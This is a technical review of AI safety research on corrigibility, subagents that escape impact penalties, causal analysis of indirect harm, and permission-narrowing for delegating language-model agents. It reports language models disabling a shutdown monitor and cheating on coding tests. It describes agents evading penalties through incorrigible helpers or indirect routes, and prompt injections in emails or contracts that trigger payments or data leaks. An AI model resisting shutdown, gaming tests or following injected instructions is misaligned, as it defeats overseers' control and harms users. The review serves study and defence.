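*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives a method for turning almost any goal into a corrigible one. In its example, a robot has to cross a tile that may send it a shutdown request. The robot can take a detour to press a button that disables the tile. Suppose the target is five turns away, the detour adds two turns, the tile sends a request nine times out of ten, and *γ* = 0.9.

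| Plan | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there and refuse to shut down | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Go straight there and accept shutdown | 0.059 | 0.690 |
| Disable the tile first, refusing any request | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| Disable the tile first, accepting any request | 0.478 | 0.578 |

The original goal makes refusal the best plan. If the designers forbade refusal, the robot would disable the tile instead. Hudson first lets the robot refuse at no cost, so that it gains nothing from a detour. The robot then receives the value each route would have had if it had refused, whether or not it really does refuse, plus a small bonus *δ* for accepting. In symbols,

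new reward = *Q*(*s*, *a*₀) + *δ* (if the agent accepts updates),

where *a*₀ is the same action combined with a refusal. The table uses *δ* = 0.1. The discount factor of the new goal is zero, so the agent considers only the reward for its present choice. The long-term planning is already in *Q*.

An agent with this goal might still build a helper that refuses to shut down. Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives the agent no incentive to create agents whose goals are not recursively corrigible. To obtain such a goal, he assumes the designers know *A*_NRC, the set of actions that create agents without recursively corrigible goals. Before applying the transformation, they subtract a penalty from the *Q* value of each action in this set. The penalty must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest values of *Q*. If values range from 0 to 10, a penalty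 of 11 lowers even the best action in the set to −1, below every action outside it.

The extended method also lets the agent refuse updates to its helpers, and rewards the agent as if it had refused them. Without the option to refuse, the agent would have a reason to avoid building corrigible helpers, since somebody might later change the helpers' goals.

Hudson proves that this works for every "basic" goal, meaning one that doesn't value the agent's goal for its own sake. He also proves that the agent loses no performance before the first request for an update, assuming that two agents taking the same action cause the same outcomes even if their goals differ. Armstrong's mind-reading subagent would break that assumption, because it responds to what its builder is trying to do. Hudson also measures performance by the goal with the penalty already subtracted. If the most productive plan was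 to build an incorrigible helper, his comparison therefore doesn't count the value lost by giving up that plan.

Most of the difficulty lies in specifying *A*_NRC. Hudson says that fully defining which actions create agents is beyond the scope of his work. As a short-term approximation, he suggests using actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This would miss an agent that gives new instructions to a model someone else trained, as well as Armstrong's robot, which fits legs to a machine by manipulating a nearby object. The robot uses the same action to build a corrigible machine or to pick up a cup, so the designers would have to define *A*_NRC by the situation as well as the action.

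A recursively corrigible subagent can still do harm. It could learn to teleport while remaining willing to shut down. Hudson accepts that an agent may cause serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, and suggests combining corrigibility with incentives for caution such as Turner's.

His experiments test only the agent's own corrigibility. In 64 training runs on a grid with a tile like the one above, the transformed agent accepted shutdown 89 per cent of the time, close to the 90 per cent chance that shutdown was requested. None of the other agents reached 10 per cent. He also gave three language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the prompt gave the ordinary goal and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. With the transformed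 goal, they disabled it only 1 per cent of the time, but still cheated about 92 per cent of the time.

### Passing values on to created agents

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines an impact penalty with a condition on created agents. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms:

1. waiting for a human's approval;
2. keeping the off-switch working;
3. telling the truth;
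4. having little impact;
5. doing its task.

The weights are ordered *α*₁ > *α*₂ > *α*₃ > *α*₄ > *α*₅, with gaps large enough that the task can't outweigh the safety terms. Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working and tells the truth.

The low-impact term extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. It averages

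| E[*u*ᵢ after doing nothing] − E[*u*ᵢ after the action] |

over a list of auxiliary functions *u*ᵢ. If the agent expects the off-switch to work with probability 0.9 after doing nothing and 0.6 after some action, the switch contributes 0.3. Despite its name, this term is not necessarily indexical. Each *u*ᵢ depends on the state of the world and need not involve what the agent could achieve. In the version published in February 2026, one of Nayebi's suggested functions is the highest probability that the rest of the world could switch the agent off within a set number of steps. That is a measure of other people's power over the agent.

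The baseline also changed between the two versions. The 2025 baseline assumed that the world stays exactly as it was when the agent does nothing, so the comparison could not account for a subagent that keeps working while its builder is idle. The 2026 baseline lets the world continue for one step, as in the stepwise inaction baseline, so the penalty misses a subagent that cuts the wires to the off-switch while its builder is idle.

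The condition on created agents has to close this gap. Nayebi includes an explicit action, "spawn", that starts a new process from a given program, set of weights or prompt. The state includes a record of every active subagent. A policy is corrigible only if, in every future round, each subagent it spawns also obeys shutdown requests, leaves the switch alone, does not increase the expected loss of human control, and spawns only subagents that do the same.

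His theorem for many rounds limits the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has a measurable impact, even if it has learned the five terms imperfectly. But the theorem defines "spawn" so that each new agent inherits its creator's values, so it does not show that an agent able to write any program would choose to pass its values on.

The conditions on the theorem are also very demanding. Let *B* be the largest possible task utility and *B*_max the sum *α*₁ + *α*₂ + *α*₃ + *α*₄ + *Bα*₅. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2*B*_max*γ*/(1 − *γ*). One of these margins is always smaller than *α*₄. Since *α*₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights, *B*_max is more than 4*α*₄, so the requirement implies

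*α*₄ > 8*α*₄*γ*/(1 − *γ*),

which is possible only if *γ* < 1/9. An agent that short-sighted would hardly bother with a subagent, since a delay of three turns would shrink any reward to less than a seven-hundredth of its value. The limit on the probability of failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/*γ* + 1/*γ*² + …, with one term per round. At *γ* = 0.1 and ten rounds, this is about 1.1 billion, so the agent's errors have to be minute before the limit means anything.

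Copying an agent's values can be ambiguous. If a rule tells the agent to protect "my off-switch", a copy of the agent will protect the copy's switch. If the rule names the original agent's switch, an exact copy has no reason to protect its own. Copying an impact limit to each subagent can also raise the total impact allowed. Ten subagents that each stay within a limit of 0.1 may together cause an impact of 1.

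Designers might prefer to inspect each new agent instead of relying on inheritance, but Nayebi proves that no program can do this for every possible agent. He imagines an agent that runs an arbitrary program and misbehaves only if the program finishes. A perfect inspector could then be used to determine whether any program will finish, but no program can solve this problem, known as the halting problem. Inspecting a fixed number of steps is feasible, but a subagent that waits until after those steps to misbehave would pass, as it would with a rollout that is too short.

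In 2025 Nayebi described his framework as implementable on current language models. In the 2026 version, he instead says that the framework is not a ready-made solution for them, and that the next step is to learn how to estimate the five terms in practice.

### Telling a subagent from a boulder

Hudson's set of forbidden actions and Nayebi's "spawn" both assume that designers can recognise when an agent is created. Limiting joint power, as the designers in Armstrong's proof would have liked to do, also requires them to say what the subagent could do.

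Deciding which objects to count as agents is hard because a machine with a fixed program is no freer to turn than a rolling rock, as *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows with its boulder example. If the designers count every moving object as if it could turn, then with a boulder one square from the red button, the robot and boulder together would have an attainable utility of 0.9 instead of 0.430, and the robot would incur a penalty of 0.470 for rolling it past. The robot could not even push a trolley down the corridor without risking a penalty. If the designers count only objects with a computer inside, the robot could avoid the penalty by building its subagent out of springs and cams.

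A formal test for agency might be more precise. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, roughly defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. To apply the test, the designers could imagine moving the blue button. A boulder would still roll along the same line, while a machine looking for the button would change course. But a machine that always takes nine steps east would fail the test, even if its builder chose those steps because they lead to the button.

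The test is more useful when the designers apply it to the builder, which is the robot. If they had moved the button before the robot acted, it would have written a different program and pushed the boulder in a different direction. Both effects therefore trace back to a choice by the robot, whether or not the boulder or the machine is an agent. The test still doesn't determine how much power the subagent has. For that, a designer would need a separate rule for which changes to the subagent's behaviour count as possible.

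Covering all other agents alike causes a different problem, because humans are then covered too. One reader of Armstrong's post considered deleting the comparison with doing nothing from the attainable-utility penalty, so that an agent could no longer avoid the penalty by acting through a subagent slightly worse than itself. But the reader saw that the agent would then have an incentive to stop any nearby human from becoming too good at an auxiliary goal. Another reader thought that an agent that could see the whole state of the world would stop people from pursuing the goal at all, but that the change might otherwise be a decent idea.

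Heitzig and Potham's objective also needs to distinguish people from machines, but for the opposite reason, because it rewards the robot for making people powerful. If the robot's model counted a subagent as a person, the robot would earn reward by giving the subagent more options. They expect the question of who counts as human to arise in very large settings. For now, telling people from machines is probably easier than telling which machines act as agents.

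### Responsibility for what another does

In the exchange about Carl and the vase, Turner called responsibility a red herring. He is right about measures that compare the world, or people's abilities, with an inaction baseline, because these measures don't require a rule for assigning blame.

But the comparison can penalize an agent for things nobody would blame it for. Suppose a robot that looks after Carl's house calls his parents to dinner, and Carl breaks the vase while they are out of the room. If he wouldn't have broken it otherwise, the robot incurs the same penalty as if it had broken the vase itself. An agent that gives useful advice could likewise incur a penalty for everything people do with that advice. It might then avoid giving advice, or steer people back towards what they would have done without it. Armstrong and Levinstein's use of probabilities helps when a reaction is hard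 to predict, as with the voter's breakfast, but an adviser can often predict the effects of good advice.

Rules about created agents have to specify who is responsible for what those agents do. Parents are usually held responsible for less as their child becomes more independent. If designers applied that principle to machines, a robot could reduce its responsibility by building a subagent that ignores its orders, which is how Armstrong's robot avoids the penalty on gaining power. The rule would have to hold the robot responsible for giving up control, even though it can no longer influence what the subagent does.

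## Writing indirect routes into the analysis

Suppose an office agent needs disk space and sends a maintenance system a request to clear some. The maintenance system sometimes deletes files that somebody still needs, a harm of size 0.5. This happens 10 per cent of the time without a request and 70 per cent of the time with one, so the request adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to the expected harm. The request also puts a customer's name in a shared log, which adds 0.05 whatever the maintenance system does, for a total of 0.35.

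If the designers assume the maintenance system would behave the same with or without the request, they calculate a penalty of 0.05, one seventh of the correct figure. If sending the request is worth 0.1 to the agent's task and *λ* = 1, the agent would send it under the smaller penalty but not under the correct one. To get the correct figure, the designers have to include the maintenance system's response to the request in their calculation.

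### Direct and indirect effects

In causal inference, the 0.05 is the direct effect of the request and the 0.30 is its indirect effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001, showed how to define an effect that travels along some causal paths and not others. Let *x* be the request, ∅ no request, *Y* the harm and *Z* what the maintenance system does. *Z*ₓ is what it would do after a request, and *Z*_∅ what it would do without one. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), a later paper with the same main title, gives formulas that amount to these:

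- total effect: E[*Y*(*x*, *Z*ₓ)] − E[*Y*(∅, *Z*_∅)] = 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35
- natural direct effect: E[*Y*(*x*, *Z*_∅)] − E[*Y*(∅, *Z*_∅)] = 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05
- natural indirect effect: E[*Y*(∅, *Z*ₓ)] − E[*Y*(∅, *Z*_∅)] = 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30

The indirect effect describes a nearly impossible world in which nobody sends the request but the maintenance system acts as if somebody had.

In this example the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but often they don't. Suppose the message also contains the password to the backups, so that a deletion after the request causes a harm of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The total effect is now 0.56, the direct effect 0.08 and the indirect effect 0.30. The remaining 0.18 arises only when the maintenance system has the password and also changes its behaviour because of the request. Designers who added the separate direct and indirect effects would miss almost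 a third of the total effect.

### Drawing the routes

A causal influence diagram shows which effects are possible without requiring numerical values. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) defines it as a graph of arrows without loops, in which some nodes are the agent's decisions, some are its utilities, and the rest describe the world. In the paper's example, a lecturer who cares about test results decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance because the decision affects attendance, which affects the results. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't influence it and so has no incentive to control it. In general, a control incentive on a variable requires a path from the decision through that variable to a utility.

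Side effects need a different test, because a side effect may have no influence on utility. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines an impact incentive on a variable *W*. It exists if, under every optimal policy *π*,

E[ *δ*(*W*^*π*, *W*^*π*′) ] > *c*,

where *π*′ is a baseline policy, *δ* measures distance and *c* is a threshold. Carey proves that a diagram allows such an incentive only if *W* and at least one utility both lie downstream of the decision.

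For the office agent, arrows run from the request to the deletion, and from the deletion to both the free disk space and the lost files. The agent's reward depends only on the disk space, so it has no incentive to control the lost files, but it may have an impact incentive on them. If the designers leave out the arrow from the request to the deletion, the lost files are no longer downstream of the decision, and the test rules out any impact on them.

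Carey's test can rule out an incentive, but a path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Designers who are unsure whether one system responds to another should therefore draw the arrow. An extra arrow leads at worst to an unnecessary check, but omitting a real one can make the test rule out an incentive that exists.

### Leaving a path out on purpose

Designers sometimes want an agent to ignore an indirect route. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider "delicate" parts of the world, meaning those that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. They train the agent on the reward it would get if the delicate variables took the values they would have had under a default action, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating them.

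If the designers treated the maintenance system as delicate, they would calculate the agent's reward as though that system had never received the request. The agent would get no credit for the space the request frees, so it would have no reason to send the request. But using the same calculation for the penalty would leave out the 0.30 of indirect harm. An indirect route can therefore be safe to omit from the task reward and still belong in the impact penalty.

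Omitting it from the reward would also deny the agent credit for useful delegation. Farquhar and colleagues add that the agent may still affect the delicate variables by accident. Their method is safe only if this accidental influence rarely does harm, and they regard proving this as an open problem.

### Effects that pass through several agents

Holding the other system fixed is easy to define for one request and one response, but harder when several agents keep reacting to one another. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Agent-Specific Effects*, using a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments and a clinician may override it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

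Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died. To find how much recommending treatment E would have helped through the clinician's reactions, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three worlds:

1. The AI recommends E, and everyone reacts as they naturally would.
2. The AI recommends C, and everything happens as it really did.
3. The AI recommends C and repeats its real later actions, but the clinician acts as in the world with E.

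The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third world and the second. An ordinary path-specific effect uses only two worlds. Depending on how the designers draw the paths, it may miss the effect of a clinician who reacts only to changes in the patient, or wrongly attribute an effect to a clinician who never overrides the AI.

Triantafyllou and colleagues collected failed treatments and found 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. They varied the clinician's trust in the AI, where a more trusting clinician overrides it less often. At a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40 per cent of the AI's alternative actions with a total effect above 0.8 had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. When the clinician always followed the AI, the average clinician-specific effect fell to zero, but the path-specific effect remained positive.

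In a follow-up, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, split the whole effect of an action into a part that passes through agents and a part that passes through the environment. They prove that

total effect = effect through agents − reverse effect through the environment.

For the reverse effect, the agents act as they would after the alternative action, but the calculation removes that action's own influence on the environment. In the password example, the maintenance system still behaves as if it had received the request, but the name and the password disappear. The expected harm falls from 0.61 to 0.35, a change of −0.26. The formula then gives 0.30 − (−0.26) = 0.56, which is the correct total. The formula includes the extra 0.18 in the environment's part.

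In one of their sepsis cases, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment failed. Overriding it would have given an 82 per cent chance of success. About 37.4 of those 82 percentage points would have come through the later decisions of the AI and the clinician, and 44.6 through changes in the patient's condition. They suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's later responses should bear only 73.5 per cent of the blame. An impact penalty would still count all 82 points.

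Their other test is closer to the office agent. A language model, the planner, tells two trained actors which coloured objects to collect and where to take them. When the researchers made one actor pick up a green object instead of a pink one, part of the effect on the reward passed through the environment. They then caused the same switch by changing the planner's instruction. The total effect was the same, but all of it passed through the agents, because the planner cannot touch anything in the grid. Designers who held the actors to their original actions would calculate an effect of zero for the instruction.

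The follow-up also divides the effect that passes through agents into a share for each agent. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each member adds to every possible group. Separate effects for the AI and the clinician differed from the joint effect by up to 95 per cent, but the Shapley shares always added up to it. Designers shouldn't use these shares as penalties, because a system that works entirely through instructions would never incur one. In the first grid test, the planner changed its delivery instruction after seeing the green object, but its share was zero because only the actors can move anything. The penalty should use the total effect of the agent's own action, and the shares can help designers decide which recipient to examine.

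All these splits depend on an assumption about chance. Suppose a recipient deletes files half the time, with or without a request. It may toss a coin and delete on heads regardless of the request, or it may delete on heads when asked and on tails when not asked. Any experiment would find the same deletion rate in both cases, but the request changes nothing in the first case and reverses the outcome every time in the second.

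Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the outcomes can be ordered so that a higher random draw never produces a lower outcome, whatever the action. This assumption excludes the second kind of recipient. In a test on a small graph, they found that using the wrong order could make the estimates much worse. Carey points out that designers can avoid the problem by comparing probabilities instead of individual outcomes. For the recipient with the coin, that comparison gives an impact of zero in both cases, and an experiment can check that result.

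### A procedure for designers

This report combines the results on subagents with these causal tools in the following procedure. None of the researchers named here proposes it in this form, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

1. List every channel through which the agent can move another system.
2. Put each recipient's response rule and memory into the state and the transition rule.
3. Write down exactly which two worlds the penalty compares.
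4. Compute the measure for the agent alone, then for the agent with its delegates.
5. Report the gap and the assumptions behind it.

The list in step 1 should include channels that carry no request. For example, an agent that leaves a password in a shared folder changes what others can do without asking them to do anything.

| Channel | How it moves another system | What the model has to record |
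|---|---|---|
| Messages | The recipient treats the text as an instruction or as information | What each recipient has read and whose instructions it follows |
| Code | A program keeps running after the agent has stopped | The program, where it runs and when it starts |
| Credentials | The holder gains access it did not have before | Who holds each key, what it opens and when it expires |
| Stored memory | Another agent, or the same agent in a later session, reads a note | The note and everyone who can read it |
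| Money | A payment buys a service or a person's help | The agent's budget and what each seller will do for a price |
| Persuasion | A person comes to believe or want something else | What the person believes and how they act on it |

Step 2 turns the list into a model. The state has to include what each recipient remembers, as with the cart that waited after a request. If the maintenance system reads its messages overnight, the state has to record any unread request. The response rule then gives a 0.7 chance of deletion if a request is waiting and 0.1 if not. Triantafyllou and colleagues' method also needs this memory in the state, because each agent in their models acts on the current state alone.

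Step 3 matters because several comparisons that sound reasonable give different results for the same request. In the table, the agent sends the request on day 1 and the maintenance system acts on day 2.

| What the penalty compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Request with no request, the maintenance system held to its behaviour without a request | 0.05 |
| Request with no request, the maintenance system free to respond, ending on day 1 | 0.05 |
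| The same, ending on day 2 | 0.35 |
| Doing nothing on day 2 with doing nothing on day 2, after the request | 0 |
| The actual world on day 2 with the world in which the agent never acted | 0.35 |

Letting the maintenance system respond is therefore not enough if the comparison ends too soon. Designers should also avoid summing the third and last rows, because both count the same harm.

Step 4 works differently for measures of change and measures of ability. For a measure of change, the agent's figure alone is 0.05 and its figure with its delegate is 0.35. For a measure of ability, suppose the designers track the most harm the agent could expect to cause if it tried, and the request is the most harmful thing it can do. They can calculate three figures:

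- 0.10 if the maintenance system behaves as it does without a request;
- 0.40 if it responds to the request as usual;
- 0.55 if it does whatever causes the most harm.

The 0.40 corresponds to the agent's own power in Armstrong's proof, and the 0.55 to joint power. The agent can gain the difference between 0.10 and 0.40 by asking. The rest, from 0.40 to 0.55, is harm that the maintenance system could do but the agent cannot reliably order. A limit on the agent's own gains misses this harm, which is small here but was the entire problem with the independent subagent beside the red button.

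The joint power figure is also useful when nobody knows the response rule, because designers can calculate it from what the recipient is able to do. However, it can be far too cautious. If the maintenance system could erase every disk in the company, the joint figure would be enormous even if the system had never done so.

For step 5, the designers would report that the request adds 0.35 to the expected harm, 0.30 of it through the maintenance system. They would also report that the 0.30 assumes the request raises the chance of deletion by 0.6. They can check this assumption by running a copy of the maintenance system 100 times with the request and 100 times without it. If the copy deleted the files in 70 of the runs with the request and 10 of the runs without it, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 0.6 would be about 0.11, and the total increase in expected harm would lie between roughly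 0.30 and 0.40. If the designers could say only that the request raises the chance of deletion by between 0.3 and 0.9, they should report a range from 0.20 to 0.50, and a cautious designer would base the penalty on the upper end.

The total effect is also the easiest to check, because designers can measure it directly by sending the request in some runs and not in others. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone generally can't determine path-specific effects that take more than one time step. If the designers are unsure how the total splits into direct and indirect effects, they can still base the penalty on the total.

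### Where the procedure is weak

The response rule is often the least certain part of the model. In their graph test, Triantafyllou and colleagues deliberately used wrong probabilities that each of six agents would move at random. The resulting estimates remained fairly good when the error in that probability was at most 0.05. But those errors were random, and an agent that plans against the model will look for errors that suit it. Suppose the agent can word its request in a thousand ways and the model underestimates the response to ten of them. Those ten carry the smallest penalties relative to the help they bring, so the agent will probably choose one. Testing ordinary requests would not reveal this, so the designers would have to test the messages the agent prefers, and test again whenever the recipient changes.

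People are harder to include than machines because designers can't run a copy of a person, and a model that predicts how a person responds to persuasion would also help an agent persuade them. An impact penalty can also give a system a reason to control people's opinions. Carey considers a system that recommends posts and may change its users' opinions. If the system is penalized for its impact on those opinions, it has to keep them close to the baseline. Carey thinks designers may want this if, for example, politically motivated authors are drawing users towards extremism and the system should suppress their posts. In other cases, people may want to be free to change their minds. A path-specific objective allows this, since the system gains nothing from moving opinions in any direction, but the objective doesn't protect users from accidental influence.

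Having several recipients also makes the model very large. Five recipients with ten bits of memory each multiply the number of states by up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Designers can simulate a sample of possible futures instead of listing every state, as Triantafyllou and colleagues did with 100 samples for each estimate. But in each simulated future, every agent has to respond each time it acts. In their grid, running the language model took more than 90 per cent of the time needed to simulate one future. Exact Shapley shares require a calculation for every possible group of agents, which is 1,024 groups for ten agents and over a million for twenty. The total effect can be calculated without these groups, which is another reason to calculate it first.

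Designers also have to decide where the agent ends. Carey's example is a learning system that chooses actions by estimating their long-term reward. If the whole system is the agent, it may have an incentive to control its future surroundings. If the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate, the same influence counts as a side effect, although nothing physical has changed. The same question arises for an office agent made of a planner and several tools. A tool's actions count as direct effects if the designers treat the tool as part of the agent, and as indirect effects if they treat it as a recipient. The total effect is the same either way, as long as the model includes the tool's response.

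The most serious objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find channels nobody listed. Suppose the designers correctly set the penalty for the request at 0.35. The agent could instead fill the disk with temporary files until the maintenance system starts an emergency clean-up. It sends no message, runs no lasting program and pays nobody, but the deletion still happens. If the model has no arrow from a full disk to the clean-up, the penalty for this plan is close to zero, so correcting the penalty for the request has given the agent a reason to fill the disk.

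The designers can look for such gaps by comparing many simulated offices with the agent switched on to many with it switched off. If more files disappear when the agent is on, it is causing the loss through some channel, whether or not that channel is on the list. This resembles the comparison behind "twenty billion questions", and it doesn't require the designers to understand the route. But the test can reveal only the routes the agent uses during testing. An agent that fills the disk only when space is unusually short may never do so in the simulations. The designers could also block every channel they haven't analysed, but the office agent needs to write to the disk to do its job.

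## Delegation by language-model agents in use

Language-model agents often act through other systems. For example, an office agent that needs disk space may not have permission to delete files, but it can send messages and write temporary files that lead a maintenance system with that permission to delete files. A language-model agent runs a language model in a loop: the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result. The steps can include calling software tools, messaging other agents and starting subagents.

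An agent's effective action space depends on what its developers connect it to. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count covers tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. If developers approve an agent to read a calendar and later connect it to email or payments, it can do far more without any change to its code.

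Designers mostly limit language-model agents with permissions for files, tools or accounts, which they can grant without estimating how much the agent will change its environment. Overman and Bayati computed a penalty for each action of a language-model agent, but they did not test it on agents that delegate. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that agents being tested had affected other organisations' systems without authorisation.

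### The confused deputy

In 1988 Hardy described a weakness of permissions known as the confused deputy. A person with less authority than a program gets the program to use its authority on their behalf. According to Surapani and colleagues, the program cannot determine which of its several authorities to apply to the request.

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user had only asked for a summary. The subagent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The payment service can identify the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email led to the call.

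Older programs usually received requests as explicit commands, but a language model receives the user's instructions and a stranger's email in the same stream of text. Whether it obeys the email depends on wording and chance. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can judge an agent's action without knowing where the instruction came from. Deleting a file is legitimate if the user asked for it and a breach if the instruction came from a web page. The paper defines an ideal function that would report which inputs an agent was following when it acted. Real defences can only approximate this function, because developers have to infer which inputs the agent followed from the workings of a neural network.

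The confused deputy resembles the subagent problem, since both safeguards judge the immediate actor and ignore the route by which the effect came about.

| | Confused deputy | Subagent problem |
|---|---|---|
| What the safeguard checks | Whether the program making the call has permission | How far the builder's own abilities have changed |
| What the check leaves out | Whose request led to the call | What the subagent can do by itself |
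| Who benefits from the gap | An outsider who lacks the authority | The agent that the safeguard is supposed to restrain |
| Control over the intermediary | The outsider gains some | The builder gives some up, if the penalty is on gains |
| What goes wrong | Somebody uses authority they were never given | The agent's penalty omits an effect or a gain in power |

The last row matters most when designers choose a remedy. A subagent that sends one confidential sentence to a stranger exceeds its authority but has little effect on the world. An agent may also do enormous damage without exceeding its authority, for example by deleting backups it has permission to delete. Correcting the permissions would prevent the leak and penalizing large changes would prevent the deletion, but neither remedy would prevent both.

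The office agent's request involves both problems if the agent has no right to delete files, because the maintenance system is then also acting as its confused deputy.

### What common frameworks check

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that passes the model's requests to tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none of them checks the details of each call against a policy before carrying it out.

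Suppose a shop gives its support agent a refund tool. The framework may check that the amount is a number and the account is a string, but an attacker's account number would also pass. In practice, the shop has authorised refunds to any account the model enters, though it meant to authorise them only for its customers.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) studied what happens when one agent passes work to another. They ran scripted scenarios in LangGraph, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of MCP. None of the three frameworks had built-in limits on delegated authority, so developers had to add their own. MCP did better, because its credentials expire and work only on the server they were issued for, but it has no rule that narrows authority when one agent delegates to another.

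Dantuluri and Sundi, whose company sells a product for controlling agents, then built a program that issues a narrower credential at each delegation. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker takes over a subagent, in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. The subagent could reach all 8,100 actions with its parent's full credential, but only 1.5 on average with the narrower one.

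The test used no language model, and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks the simulation assigned. The result shows that the program enforces its limits, but not that a developer would know where to set them. The count also gives reading one record the same weight as erasing a database. But it does measure what the subagent can do, which a penalty on the builder's own abilities leaves out.

### A chain from a user to a subagent

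The narrower credential is an example of scope attenuation, the rule that a delegate receives no more authority than its delegator holds, and usually less. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes that an agent pass on access only to the resources a subtask needs. A permission could also specify the operation, such as reading certain rows of a table without changing them. The paper suggests a separate kind of permission for passing permissions on, since an agent can be competent to use a tool but a poor judge of who else should have it.

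Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, work this out for a user who asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract. This agent, the orchestrator, delegates the formatting to a subagent. Each of them holds a grant

*G* = ⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩,

where *h* is the holder, *p* the purpose, *L* the kinds of data it may carry, *O* the operations it may perform and *S* the places it may send data. The number *d* says how many further levels of delegation may follow, and *r* records whether anyone has revoked the grant. Suppose the designers allow one level below the orchestrator.

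| | Orchestrator | Formatter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
| Data | Confidential clauses | Confidential clauses |
| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send |
| Destinations | The user, internal systems | The user |
| Further levels of delegation | 1 | 0 |

The new grant *c* is valid only if its purpose falls within that of its parent *p* and

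*L*_c ⊆ *L*_p, *O*_c ⊆ *O*_p, *S*_c ⊆ *S*_p and *d*_c < *d*_p.

A monitor outside the language model checks these conditions, and every later action, as follows:

1. A trusted program turns the user's request into the orchestrator's grant.
2. The orchestrator requests a grant for the formatter. If it asked for an outside web address as a destination, the monitor would refuse, because the orchestrator has no such destination to pass on.
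3. Somebody has hidden an instruction in the contract to send its restrictive clauses to that address. The formatter's model obeys and proposes to send them. The monitor finds that the address is not on the formatter's list and blocks the action.
4. The formatter tries to start a helper of its own. Its *d* is 0, so the monitor refuses.
5. The user cancels the task, which revokes the orchestrator's grant and every grant below it. If the formatter still has work in its queue and tries to finish it an hour later, the monitor refuses that too.

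*Overlaying Governance* adds conditions to such a chain. A delegation may expire at a set time, hold only inside the company's network, or require the approval of several people. The system checks the conditions at each request, so an agent can lose its authority partway through a task. This helps with long tasks, because a call that was proper as the first step may no longer be proper as the fiftieth, as Surapani and colleagues point out.

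The framework also makes every permission traceable to a human. *Overlaying Governance* proves that an agent can use a resource only if some human has permission to use it, an unbroken series of valid delegations leads from that human to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. An auditor who finds that a subagent opened a document can follow the delegations back to the person whose authority the subagent used.

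However, the proof doesn't establish that each delegation is narrower than the one before. The framework leaves designers in each field to define which scopes count as narrower. A valid chain also doesn't show that the person wanted the action. In the paper's example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which gives one subagent the right to read documents and another the right to change code. A malicious document can't make the reading subagent change code, but it could distort that subagent's report. The report could then lead the planner to request a change that Alice never wanted, even though every step had valid authority.

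People also need to know what happened further down the chain. If agent A delegates to B and B to C, A may be unable to observe C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B send A a signed report on C's work, and that a third party certify B's ability to monitor. A then checks B's supervision instead of C's work. This is one answer to Falcone and Castelfranchi's question of who checks the result, though A's assurance is only as reliable as B's certificate. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that in a long chain each agent may carry out any request that does not trigger a safety filter, and so pass small misunderstandings down the chain.

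### Authority and power

With attenuation, an agent and all the subagents below it can never hold more authority from that chain than the agent was given. Under Armstrong's inequality, by contrast, the joint power of an agent and a subagent can be far larger than the agent's own.

If the designers of the teleporter corridor had forbidden the robot to step on glowing squares, and the subagent had inherited this rule, the subagent could not have learned to teleport, even after the robot gave up control of it. But something other than the robot would have had to enforce the rule on anything the robot built.

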